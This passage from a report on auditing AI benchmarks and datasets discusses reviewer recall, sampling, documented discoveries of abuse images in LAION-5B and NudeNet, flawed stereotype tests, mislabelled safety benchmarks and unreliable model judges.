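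*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell targets from other objects, but it had a large effect on how much evidence they wanted before reporting a target. So people who search for rare things can still recognise them, but miss more of them because they say "nothing here" more readily in doubtful cases. Asking reviewers to flag anything doubtful might therefore catch some of the harms they would otherwise miss, though it would also produce more false alarms.

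The meta-analysis found no significant difference between professionals and novices. But small studies tended to report larger effects, which may indicate publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Most low-prevalence conditions used a prevalence between 2% and 5%, far higher than that of the harms in NudeNet. The effect was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Dataset reviewers normally don't get this feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate how much they miss.

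### From searching images to reading text

Caruso and colleagues pooled experiments that used letters, shapes, objects, baggage and medical images. Applying their results to someone reading exam questions or social media posts is an extrapolation, and one well-known experiment with text suggests the opposite.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to act as an ethics review board and decide on 240 research proposals. After 96 proposals, clearly unethical ones became rarer for some participants, who then began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had accepted earlier. Participants who saw a steady mix did not make this shift. In another experiment, participants judging whether dots were blue counted more shades as blue when blue dots became rare, even when the researchers paid them to stay consistent.

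Caruso and colleagues think feedback explains much of the difference. People who are repeatedly told that "no" was correct learn that targets are rare. Without feedback, people who keep answering "no" may start to doubt their own standard. Caruso and colleagues discuss one study in which novices and experts identified diseased blood cells, and neither group became significantly more reluctant to report a target when they got no feedback. But radiologists seldom get immediate feedback either, and those in the clinic still missed 30% of the cancers.

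Reviewing text probably involves both search and judgement. Noticing a home address in the middle of a long passage is a search, and a reviewer who has seen hundreds of harmless passages may well skim past it. Deciding whether a joke demeans its target is a judgement about something the reviewer has already noticed, and rarity might make that judgement stricter, which would raise recall on borderline items and lower precision. However, Levari's participants saw unethical proposals become rarer partway through, while a benchmark reviewer may see almost none from the start. Recall on text therefore can't be inferred from the visual results, but they are a reason to measure it, for example by planting known bad items.

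### Time and attention

The five seconds per image in the cases above is generous to the dataset's authors. The six radiologists took about three hours to read their 100 cases, or nearly two minutes per case. A photograph is easier to read than a set of mammograms, but five seconds is barely enough to read a street sign in the background or consider whether the people in the picture agreed to be there.

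With a fixed number of hours, reading faster covers more items but probably lowers recall. The limit, 3/(rn), depends only on the product of recall (r) and the number of items read (n). In ten hours, a reviewer can read 7,200 items for five seconds each or 1,800 for twenty seconds each, so the slower reading gives a better limit only if it more than quadruples recall. Skimming can therefore be the better way to learn whether a huge dataset contains a fairly obvious harm. Slow reading makes more sense for a benchmark small enough to finish, because extra time can only improve recall.

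Slowing people down doesn't necessarily help. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including forcing slower responses, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one raised detection. That remedy mixed in short bursts of trials where targets were common and people got feedback, but it also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some simple laboratory tasks, part of the problem is that people get used to pressing the "no" key and press it too soon. A reviewer clicking through thousands of harmless items could fall into the same habit.

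Attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people miss the rare ones mainly when their minds wander. Eye-tracking studies in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. These studies don't measure how recall changes over a week of reading benchmark items. The older research on vigilance isn't a direct guide either, because it used brief signals, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, while a reviewer can look at an item for as long as the schedule allows. Still, a reviewer judging 4,400 items will probably read the last hundred less carefully than the first. Giving each reviewer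 the items in a different random order at least keeps them from all being tired when they reach the same items.

### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

Two reviewers who each miss 40% of bad items will together miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4) if they miss items at random and independently. At the other extreme, if some items are hard to see and both reviewers miss exactly those, the second reviewer adds nothing.

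Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, measured where people fall between these extremes. They asked participants to find a letter T among Ls and showed every display twice. When the letters were clear, the share of targets missed both times was about what random errors would produce. When the letters were faint and the background noisy, people often missed the same targets again. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* found a similar pattern. In one condition, people missed the same target twice in 12.8% of displays, compared with the 6.8% that random errors would produce. Both studies compared two attempts by the same person, so two different people might overlap less, though hard-to-see targets are likely to be hard for everyone.

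Shared blind spots can have a large effect on an audit. Suppose no reviewer on the team would recognise 20% of the bad items, and each reviewer misses a random quarter of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 40% of the bad items, half of them because of the shared blind spot.

| Reviewers | Recall if misses are independent | Recall with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |
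| 3 | 94% | 79% |
| Any number | Approaches 100% | Never above 80% |

Ethics reviewers probably miss harms more from lack of knowledge than from failing to notice what is in front of them. Only 13 of the 105 NeurIPS ethics reviewers in 2021 knew about legal compliance, so two picked at random would both lack that knowledge about 77% of the time. A reviewer who doesn't know that a phrase is a slur in another dialect will miss it on every reading. In such cases, a second reviewer with a different background helps more than one with the same training.

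A second reviewer is still useful, especially against lapses of attention. The reviewers should work separately, because having two people search together was one of the seven remedies that failed to raise detection. If the team removes an item only when both reviewers flag it, recall falls below that of either reviewer alone.

### Harms that come in clusters

Harmful items often come from the same source. One careless upload may add thirty photographs of the same family to a dataset, and most of the threats in a text dataset may come from one forum.

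A simple random sample gives a correct upper limit on the share of bad items in the whole dataset, however they are arranged, but it shows little about any small part. If a source supplied 100 of 10,000 items, a random sample of 500 will include about five of them. Even if all five are clean, nearly half of that source's items could be private photographs (0.55⁵ is about 5%), even when the limit for the whole benchmark is low.

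The odds of detection get much worse if the reviewer picks whole batches instead of single items. Suppose the 10,000 items come in 200 files of 50, and the reviewer reads ten random files in full, which is also 500 items. If all the bad items are in one file, the chance of missing every one is 95%, whether there are five of them or fifty. For a harm like this, the sample size is effectively ten. Reading the first 500 rows of a dataset is worse still, because rows from one source are often next to each other and the choice isn't random.

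Stratified sampling makes use of the clustering. The auditor divides the dataset into groups (strata), such as by source, language, or whether an image shows a face, and decides separately how many items to read from each. Suppose the dataset contains 9,500 exam questions and 500 social media posts, and ten of these items are bad. Suppose also that reviewers have time to read 500 items and recognize every bad item they read.

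| How reviewers spend 500 readings | Chance of missing all ten if they are among the posts | Chance of missing all ten if they are among the exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole benchmark | 60% | 60% |
| 300 posts and 200 exam questions | About 0.01% | 81% |
| All 500 posts | 0% | 100% |

The gain comes from oversampling the risky group. If posts made up only 5% of the readings, matching their share of the benchmark, the chance of missing all ten bad posts would stay at about 60%. Most of the gain remains even with imperfect recall. At 60% recall, the second plan misses all ten about 1% of the time, compared with about 74% for the simple random sample.

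When reviewers sample one part of a benchmark more heavily than another, the overall estimate must weight each part by its size. Suppose a benchmark has 500 posts and 9,500 exam questions, and reviewers flag 6 of 300 sampled posts and none of 200 sampled exam questions. The 2% rate among sampled posts suggests about 10 bad posts in all, or 0.1% of the benchmark's 10,000 items. Pooling the two samples would give 6 in 500, or 1.2%, because it overweights the posts. Up to about 1.5% of the exam questions, or roughly 140, could still be bad even though reviewers flagged none in their sample.

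The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of guessing wrong about where the harm is. Such a guess depends on knowing where each item came from and on the auditor's idea of what is risky, which may miss the same things the reviewers miss. In this example, reserving 200 readings for the exam questions hardly reduces the chance of detecting the harm if the guess is right, and gives about a one-in-five chance of discovering the mistake if the guess is wrong.

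## What harms to people in the data have got past review?

Reviewers who open a harmful photograph of a person often can't recognise the harm, though the sampling limits above assume they have some chance of doing so. A photo of a stranger on a beach can look the same whether or not she agreed to it, and a viewer can't reliably tell whether a young person in an explicit photo is 17 or 18. Most of the evidence on such harms comes from training data, but one early audit examined a benchmark.

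### ImageNet

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *LARGE DATASETS*, audited the best-known part of ImageNet, about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories used in an image recognition competition. They report that the builders of ImageNet and similar collections had neither the consent of the people pictured nor approval from an ethics review board. They list six large image datasets and count zero consensual images in each. That presumably means nobody asked for consent, since some of the people may not have minded.

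In their audit, Prabhu and Birhane first ran models over the images to estimate, among other things, people's age and gender and how likely each image was to be sexual. They then used the results to choose images to examine by hand, and found pornographic images and voyeuristic photographs. In some of these, the picture itself suggested that the subject had not consented.

Prabhu and Birhane found other harms only when they looked outside the dataset. Using reverse image search, they easily matched people in such photographs, most of them women, to real names. These people included teachers, medical professionals and professors. Prabhu and Birhane alerted the curators but published no details, because publicity could have led others to the same images. In Open Images, another large collection, they found photographs of children taken from the photo site Flickr without consent, and verified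 this with the uploader. Open Images relies on Creative Commons licences, which cover permission to copy a photo but not the consent of the person in it.

The curators of Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million pictures, withdrew the dataset after press coverage of the audit. Prabhu and Birhane released their code and results as a template for other audits. They proposed that curators publish an audit card with each dataset, stating the dataset's goals, how they collected it and its known shortcomings. They also wanted ethics board review to be mandatory for large datasets.

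### What the reviews of LAION-5B concluded

Two years later, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) did ask a university whether they needed a board's review for their dataset, LAION-5B. *LAION-5B* describes how they built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a caption, to cut about 50 billion images to just under 6 billion. The dataset contains links and captions, and users download the images themselves.

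According to their datasheet, the University of Washington's human subjects office told them that the work did not need a board's review, because the data were public and the team did not intervene with the people depicted. The datasheet adds that "the NeurIPS ethics review determined that the work has no serious ethical issues".

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) answer the same question with almost the same words in *DATACOMP*, a benchmark for comparing ways to select image-text data. At least six people helped write both papers, so the two are not independent sources. Gadre and colleagues took stricter precautions than LAION, such as discarding images that a classifier rated as explicit and blurring faces, but acknowledged that their own dataset had no formal ethics review.

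If the datasheet is accurate and technical reviewers flagged LAION-5B that year, the word "serious" implies that it was among the papers for which Luccioni and colleagues reported minor issues or none.

The reviewers had plenty of information about the possible harms. Schuhmann and colleagues stated in the datasheet that they had not notified the people in the data. They argued that website owners consent to crawling by using robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may open, but admitted that the people in the photographs might never have agreed to the upload. They also knew that the data included sexually explicit and abusive material. They tagged much of it instead of removing it so that researchers could study it, and warned against using the dataset as it stood to train models for products.

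So the lack of consent wasn't hidden. If the datasheet reports the outcome correctly, the reviewers either didn't consider it serious or thought the precautions were enough. Many image datasets at the time had the same problem, which may have made it look normal.

The failure over the abuse images was different because no one had established whether the dataset contained any. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that they had used CLIP to filter out illegal content, and that automated filters in general were likely to miss some harmful images.

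### Warnings before the discovery

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) traces the warnings to 2021. In a public chat that year, LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, said the team had tried to remove such material but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". Google developers who audited LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor, found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and judged it unfit for public use.

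In August 2022, someone alerted Hugging Face, a site that hosted the LAION-5B dataset, to one of the dataset's captions, which seemed to refer to paedophilia. A LAION-5B engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and he had removed it anyway. The AI researcher Alex Champandard then raised the problem publicly. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, responded that people had put a lot of time and energy into looking for abuse images and found none.

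Mitchell was probably right about the effort, but people looking for such images by ordinary means had little chance of confirming one. Although they could read suspicious captions, in the United States most could not legally open the images to check.

### How Thiel found the images

David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began searching LAION-5B in September 2023 after a tip from Champandard. He used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, he explains that the first sample produced no matches. Checking every link in the dataset would have taken about 37 years at the default limit of about five queries a second.

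He therefore started with the links that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be explicit. When PhotoDNA reported a match, he sent the link to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such images and could confirm or rule out the match. He then used the numerical summaries that CLIP produces to search the dataset for entries similar to the confirmed images. In one segment, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, searches based on 27 matches returned 2,773 results. Across the dataset, this method gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates to scan.

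Two further checks covered some of PhotoDNA's gaps. A classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, flagged possible abuse images that were not on any list, and the Canadian Centre examined the most likely ones. Thiel also compared exact fingerprints in LAION's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of such images. The Stanford researchers did not view any abuse images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

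*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. The other 2,218 may also have been harmful, because the Canadian Centre could not always confirm an image and its staff sometimes could not judge a person's age.

Thiel thought his count was too low, mainly because the lists of known images are incomplete and about 30% of the links he checked were already dead. He guessed that the true number could be two to five times what he had found. LAION-5B also contained intimate photographs that the people in them probably never wanted to share. These are harder to count because fingerprint matching can't show whether the people in them object.

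### LAION's reply and the cleaned version

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It said that it had zero tolerance for illegal content, distributed only links, and had used its own "rigorous filters" before release. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint was fair, because security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first so that it can act.

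Thiel gave LAION some credit for trying to filter its data. But the filter looked for concepts such as "underaged", a legal category that an image model can't really recognise. He said that LAION could easily have removed every known abuse image while building the dataset, with help from a child safety organisation. He told Fortune (2023) that the people behind it seemed to him to be AI enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures.

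Bryce Westlake, a forensic science researcher, told 404 Media that removing all abuse images was impossible. Removing all known images is a more modest standard. LAION's openness made the discovery possible. Thiel suspected that other image generators had similar problems to varying degrees, but outsiders could not inspect their training data.

In August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. LAION had computed exact fingerprints of the images in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could compare them with its partners' lists without opening any links.

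| Source of the list | Size of the list | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All lists, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

Thiel's short list produced the most matches because it came from a search of LAION-5B itself, but it did not match 522 of the 2,236 links. Some of those links had probably gone dead before he could check them.

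LAION called 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to suspected abuse images known to its partners, and said it refuted claims of many thousands. The number can't refute those claims, because resizing or cropping an image completely changes its exact fingerprint. LAION could therefore have missed altered copies of known images, as well as any image that was not on a list. The figure is also about 2.2 times Thiel's 1,008, which is within the range he had guessed. LAION is probably right, though, that many of the 2,236 links no longer worked.

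If LAION had deleted only those links, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of links to abuse images. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries with suspicious words in the caption and a high score for explicit content. The main version lost about 65 million entries and a stricter one about 176 million.

Human Rights Watch had sent LAION 399 links to legal photographs that might reveal private information about children. LAION checked them and could confirm only some as private, but removed all the matching links to be safe. People who had examined the content still did not fully agree on what was harmful.

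LAION concluded that filters alone cannot reliably keep abuse images out of a dataset this large, and recommended that anyone building datasets from the web obtain lists from expert organisations.

### NudeNet

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection reached a similar conclusion in 2025 about NudeNet, a dataset used to build detectors of explicit images. Its images came from social media, image hosting services and adult sites, and the dataset had been available since June 2019 on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data. The Centre does not describe any ethics review of the dataset before its release.

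The Centre's staff combined image matching with manual review to find the nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images. They did not search for abuse images unknown to them, so the true number may be higher. After the Centre sent a removal notice, the identified images were no longer available from the site.

Some of the images showed visibly young children, and anyone who opened them could have recognised the problem. Others showed people who were, or appeared to be, past puberty but under 18, and their age is much harder to judge by eye. Looking at every image in the collection for five seconds would have taken about 970 hours, or half a year of full-time work, and would still have left the age of many people in this second group uncertain.

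Reviewers of later research had more chances to catch the problem. The Centre found over 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. A reviewer of one of those 29 papers would have had to ask where someone else's classifier got its training data, and the paper's own dataset might have given no reason to ask.

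The Centre wants those who distribute or use training data to check it for abuse images, if necessary with organisations that can verify them. It also wants distributors to give users a way to report any they find, and governments to pass laws on ethical AI development. It says ethics boards should examine AI proposals closely, ask about the source data, and require researchers to take reasonable steps to ensure that the data contain no abuse images and do not violate children's privacy.

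A board could follow this advice without viewing any images. It could ask which list the researchers had checked the data against, and when. But this only helps if the project reaches the board, and it may not under the American exemption for public data.

### Nude images in published research

In *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research*, Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues (2025) analysed how researchers obtain and handle nude images in 153 computer science papers. They found that researchers regularly collected the images without the consent of the people in them. Researchers use the images to train, test and benchmark nudity detectors, and typically scrape them from the internet or take them from existing datasets. Most of the images presumably show adults, and they may be legal.

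Some researchers published nude images with the faces uncensored, and some intentionally collected and shared abusive content. Cintaqia and colleagues argue that distributing such images perpetuates image-based sexual abuse, whatever the research is for. A person whose former partner posted her photo online has no more control over a university's copy than over the original post.

The papers came from computing venues, whose reviewers could have seen an uncensored face printed in a figure. Better detection tools would have done little to prevent this. Cintaqia and colleagues point instead to how few norms govern the use of nude images, and call on publishing venues to act.

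A researcher might reply that nudity detectors protect people from unwanted images and can't be tested without realistic examples. Cintaqia and colleagues want nudity detection to balance people's control over their images with concrete research goals, and they don't ask for the research to stop. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether useful detectors require images from people who never consented. Such images are easy to scrape, but that doesn't show that detectors need them. Cintaqia and colleagues reviewed only research that uses nude images, so their review can't show how common the problem is in other benchmarks.

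### What reviewers could not learn from the images

In several of these cases, the decisive evidence came from outside the dataset.

| Question about an image | What the image can show | Evidence that auditors used |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a known abuse image? | Sometimes enough to cause suspicion | A match with a reference list, which the Canadian Centre then confirmed where it could |
| Did the person agree to its use? | Occasionally, that they were unaware of the camera | For the children's photos in Open Images, contact with the uploader |
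| Can a stranger identify the person? | A face or a name | Reverse image search |

Ethics experts are no better than anyone else at answering these questions by looking at the data. Answering the first requires a list that most reviewers don't have and an organization legally allowed to view the image. Whether someone can be identified depends on what else is online, so the answer can change after the review even if the dataset doesn't.

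Consent is the hardest of the three to check once the photos have been collected. The abuse audits could use millions of image fingerprints, but the auditors of ImageNet and Open Images had no such list of people who objected to the use of their photos. Auditors could contact the uploaders of a few pictures but hardly of a million, and an uploader may not know what the person in the picture wanted. Those who take or collect the photos are best placed to ask for consent, at the time they do so.

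## What harms lie in the labels, questions and scores?

Many people pictured in ImageNet would probably have objected to their labels, even if they had all agreed to the use of their photographs. The full collection took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, which includes slurs and insults. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), a review of 14 image datasets, cites a study by Kaiyu Yang and colleagues, some of them from the ImageNet team. They found that 1,593 of the 2,832 categories for people (56%) were potentially offensive.

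In 2019, Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen launched ImageNet Roulette, a website where people could upload photographs of themselves and see how a model trained on ImageNet labelled them. The labels included "alcoholic" and "rape suspect", and people of colour could receive racial slurs. A week after the launch, the ImageNet team took the person categories offline for maintenance.

A reviewer who looked only at the photographs would have missed these harms, because an ordinary portrait becomes offensive only when someone labels it "rape suspect". The category names are much easier to check than the images. At five seconds each, one person could read all 2,832 in four hours. Tiny Images also took its labels from WordNet. Its pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, too small for a person to inspect properly, but anyone could have read the labels. The ImageNet competition set that Prabhu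 and Birhane audited lacks the full collection's many person categories, so reviewing that popular subset wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### Tests of stereotypes

Some benchmarks include stereotypes on purpose, to test whether a language model has learned them. Many use pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Boys are good at math" and "Girls are good at math", and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four benchmarks made of contrasting sentence pairs. They used a method from the social sciences to examine what each benchmark's creators wanted to measure and whether the pairs could measure it. They found that the creators often hadn't clearly stated what they wanted to measure, and had relied on ambiguous or unstated assumptions about stereotyping.

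A sentence pair can fail as a test of bias for simple reasons of grammar or meaning. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Working women can't be good mothers". Replacing "women" with "men" produces a sentence about men being good mothers, which is improbable whatever the model has learned about working parents. The paper excludes such sentences from its own tests.

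They mainly argue that even a well-formed pair can mislead. They took the two sentences about math, added a version of each with the opposite claim, and scored all four with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Each score is the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) of the sentence's ending, and a score closer to zero means a more probable ending.

| Ending | Score after "Boys" | Score after "Girls" | More probable for |
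|---|---|---|---|
| are good at math | −3.15 | −2.82 | Girls |
| are bad at math | −3.26 | −2.78 | Girls |

A benchmark with only the first row would suggest that the model favours girls in mathematics. But the second row shows a larger gap in the same direction for the opposite claim. Subtracting one gap from the other, as Stepanova and colleagues propose, gives −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15, which points slightly towards the familiar stereotype about boys. The association is also tiny, since converting the scores into a choice between the two endings gives "good" about 53% after "Boys" and 49% after "Girls". The single pair therefore gave the wrong direction and made a very weak association look clear.

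Across nine model configurations and four languages, 17% to 30% of the stereotypes had the same contradiction, with both an attribute and its opposite more probable for the same group. Stepanova and colleagues propose a second measure, based on how much knowing the group helps to predict which ending the model favours. This measure has no direction, so strong biases in opposite directions can't average out to zero.

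Language models wrote the opposite sentences for this study, although native speakers accepted about 94% to 98% of those they checked. Like the old measures, the new ones rely on sentence probabilities, which don't always match what a model writes in a conversation. The new measures fix a logical fault in the test, but someone still has to decide which associations matter and to whom.

### Culture and language

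A question can also treat a stereotype as the correct answer. AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, found examples while checking existing benchmarks they planned to use in QIMMA, a public ranking of language models on Arabic tests. Two language models scored each question on ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the text was readable and the answer correct. Native Arabic speakers then reviewed any question that either model scored below 7 or for which the models' scores differed significantly.

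Leaving aside two sets of programming problems, they discarded 588 of about 52,200 questions (1.1%). The rates varied widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions checked | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | School, university and professional subjects | 14,163 | 436 (3.1%) |
| MizanQA | Moroccan law | 1,769 | 41 (2.3%) |
| PalmX | Islamic studies and general culture | 3,001 | 25 (0.8%) |
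| MedAraBench | Medicine | 4,960 | 33 (0.7%) |
| ArabCulture | Everyday culture in 13 countries | 3,482 | 7 (0.2%) |
| AraTrust | Trust and safety | 522 | 0 |

Many of the faults were unrelated to culture, such as garbled text, questions with no correct option, and references to missing tables. The discard rate exceeded 80% in some ArabicMMLU subjects, probably because of how its creators had processed the source material. The programming problems were kept, but 88% of the instructions in one set and 81% in the other needed better Arabic.

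The cultural faults were most evident in ArabCulture. Some of its questions attributed the same behaviour or values to a whole nation, or to all men or all women, and the answer key marked the generalisation as correct. A model can therefore earn the point by repeating the stereotype, and lose it by picking a more careful answer. Correct answers can also differ between Arab countries, so AlQadi and colleagues recommend accepting several answers when the answer depends on culture.

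Seven discarded questions is probably an undercount. None of the ten criteria mentions stereotypes, and the models were instructed to pass a question on factual accuracy if they were uncertain. A well-written question with a stereotyped answer could score 10 from both models and never reach a native speaker. The threshold can also let ordinary mistakes through. A question that fails only on answer correctness and factual accuracy still scores 8, so nobody reviews it unless the models disagree.

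### Wrong labels in safety tests

Many companies use guard models to block harmful chatbot responses. Researchers test a guard model by comparing its verdicts with a benchmark's labels, so the result depends on those labels being right. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) checked some of these labels in *CourtGuard*. In their system, two language models argue over whether a response breaks a written safety policy, and a third gives a verdict. When the verdict differed from the benchmark's label, three people examined the case and reversed the label only if all three agreed with the system.

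In a sample of 150 items from BeaverTails, 22 labels (14.67%) were reversed, as were 39 (14.44%) in a sample of 270 from ToxicChat. Some labels in other benchmarks had missed real dangers. One response that explained how to make an illegal drug to someone who claimed to be a researcher was labeled "safe". Other labels were too strict. In BeaverTails, a description of the foxglove plant that warned about its toxicity was labeled "unsafe", as were statistics on taxi drivers.

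If a company compares two guard models on a benchmark that labels the drug instructions safe, the guard that blocks them scores lower than the one that lets them through. With enough labels like this, the company may choose the worse guard and truthfully tell its customers that it did better on a standard safety test. This can harm people who appear nowhere in the data. Labels that are too strict also do harm, by favouring guards that block useful warnings, such as the one about foxglove.

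The reversal rates are hard to interpret as error rates, though, because many reversals reflect different definitions of safety, as Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge. ToxicChat, for example, labels what the user wrote as well as attempts to trick the chatbot, so an item can count as toxic even if the chatbot's response is empty. Across all eight datasets in the study, the number of "unsafe" labels fell only from 817 to 799, so the reversals were not mostly cases where a dangerous response had been labelled safe.

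The three reviewers looked only at cases where the system disagreed with the label, so they could not find errors that the system and the benchmark shared. Each label they reversed turned one of the system's apparent mistakes into a correct answer, so the corrected labels favor the system. Even the reviewers' unanimous verdicts can be open to dispute. They marked as unsafe a response to a request for help finding garages that break up stolen cars, although the response's advice included contacting the police.

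Checking every item before release avoids the problem of looking only at disagreements. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark made up of records of AI agents' actions, two graduate students on the author team read each record, and a third settled disagreements. They changed only 5 of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts but 165 of the finer labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure and the resulting harm. These corrections would barely affect a pass rate, but without them a developer trying to find out why an agent failed could have investigated the wrong cause.

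### When a model does the scoring

Many newer tests have no fixed label for each response, because the responses don't exist until someone runs the model. A second language model then judges them, and its mistakes directly affect the score. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checks one such judge, GPT-4o-mini, against human labels on 100 responses it had judged safe and 100 it had judged unsafe.

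The judge agreed with the human labels on 93% of responses, but 13 of the 14 disagreements were unsafe responses that it had called safe. Its "safe" verdicts were wrong 13% of the time and its "unsafe" verdicts 1% of the time. If those error rates held for a chatbot and the judge marked 10% of its responses unsafe, about 22% would actually be unsafe. The error would probably be smaller for a safer chatbot, because it would give fewer unsafe responses for the judge to miss.

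A better judge doesn't necessarily solve this. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports ten harmful responses that another safety judge had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both much more capable than GPT-4o-mini, caught the same one and missed the other nine. The sample is small, and some of the human labels may be wrong, because two annotators disagreed on 29 of the study's 200 responses and one annotator's view then prevailed. If the labels are right, asking several models to judge the same response adds less protection than it seems to, as does adding a second human reviewer who misses the same harms as the first.

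### Wrong answers in a medical test

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as one for stroke risk. Its creators used GPT-3.5 to match notes with questions and GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts, then calculated the answers with ordinary code. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) rechecked the benchmark's 1,047 test questions in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*.

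Five runs of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, calculated each answer without seeing the original. The runs agreed well enough on 887 questions. In 220 of these, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 couldn't be answered from the notes. Together these make up 27% of the test. One original answer seems to have come from confusing haemoglobin with albumin, and another included a correction for high blood sugar although the patient's blood sugar was low.

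Three physicians then calculated the answers to 50 of the most disputed questions. The original answers matched theirs in 10 cases and the new ones in 37, so by the physicians' standard even the new answers were wrong about a quarter of the time. Ye and colleagues chose the questions with the largest disagreements, so the original answers' 80% error rate on these 50 can't be generalized to the whole benchmark. Only one physician answered each question, so the study can't show how often physicians would disagree with one another.

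These errors lowered the measured accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points, so they didn't make the models look safer than they were. The clearer danger arises when developers reuse benchmark answers as training targets. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one on the original answers and one on the new ones. On the 50 questions that the physicians had answered, the first copy averaged 38.4% late in training and the second averaged 51.9%.

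On the 66 unanswerable questions, a model gets credit for inventing the expected number but not for correctly replying that the notes lack the necessary information. This is close to the opposite of what the test should encourage in a tool that doctors might use.

### Do tests of the same thing agree?

A benchmark can have correct answers and inoffensive questions and still measure something other than what its name suggests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked for this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 on safety and 17 on capabilities. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as bias, refusal or reasoning, and compared how each one ranked the models. Two benchmarks that measure the same concept should rank the models in a similar order, and their rankings should resemble each other more than they resemble the ranking from a benchmark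 for a different concept.

The safety benchmarks often failed the first of these checks, since rankings from tests of the same concept were only weakly related. The capability benchmarks did poorly on the second, because tests of different abilities often agreed as closely as tests of the same one. In some cases, two rankings agreed more closely when their tests shared a format, such as multiple choice, than when they shared a concept.

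If two bias tests rank the same models differently, a good result on one can't support the general claim that a model is unbiased, and a company can publish whichever result is more favorable. Weak agreement between tests doesn't prove that any particular one is bad, because "bias" may cover several things that vary separately. Desai and colleagues also point out that few if any benchmarks have had the validation needed to serve as a trusted standard for comparison.

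Desai and colleagues' most striking case is BBQ, a bias test that asks questions about people from different social groups. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. They cite similar evidence from an earlier analysis by Burnell and colleagues. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. A company could therefore improve its published bias result mainly by making its model better at reasoning.

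Better reasoning may also reduce some kinds of bias, for instance by stopping a model from drawing conclusions that the text doesn't support. So BBQ still has some value, but the finding makes it a poor choice as the only test. No expert could have discovered this by reading the questions, because it shows up only in the scores of many models on many tests.

### Benchmarks of dangerous knowledge

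Some benchmarks test whether a model knows things that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Developers need such tests to decide which safeguards a model requires. But the questions can also save an attacker much of the searching, because specialists have already picked out the important facts from a large literature and checked the answers. An attacker could also use the test to find the most helpful available model, or to train one.

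Checking each question separately may not reveal this, because every fact could be public even if the collection is not available anywhere else. CourtGuard's instructions include two questions that would suit a whole benchmark as well as a single response: does it bring together information from scattered specialist sources, and does it reduce trial and error?

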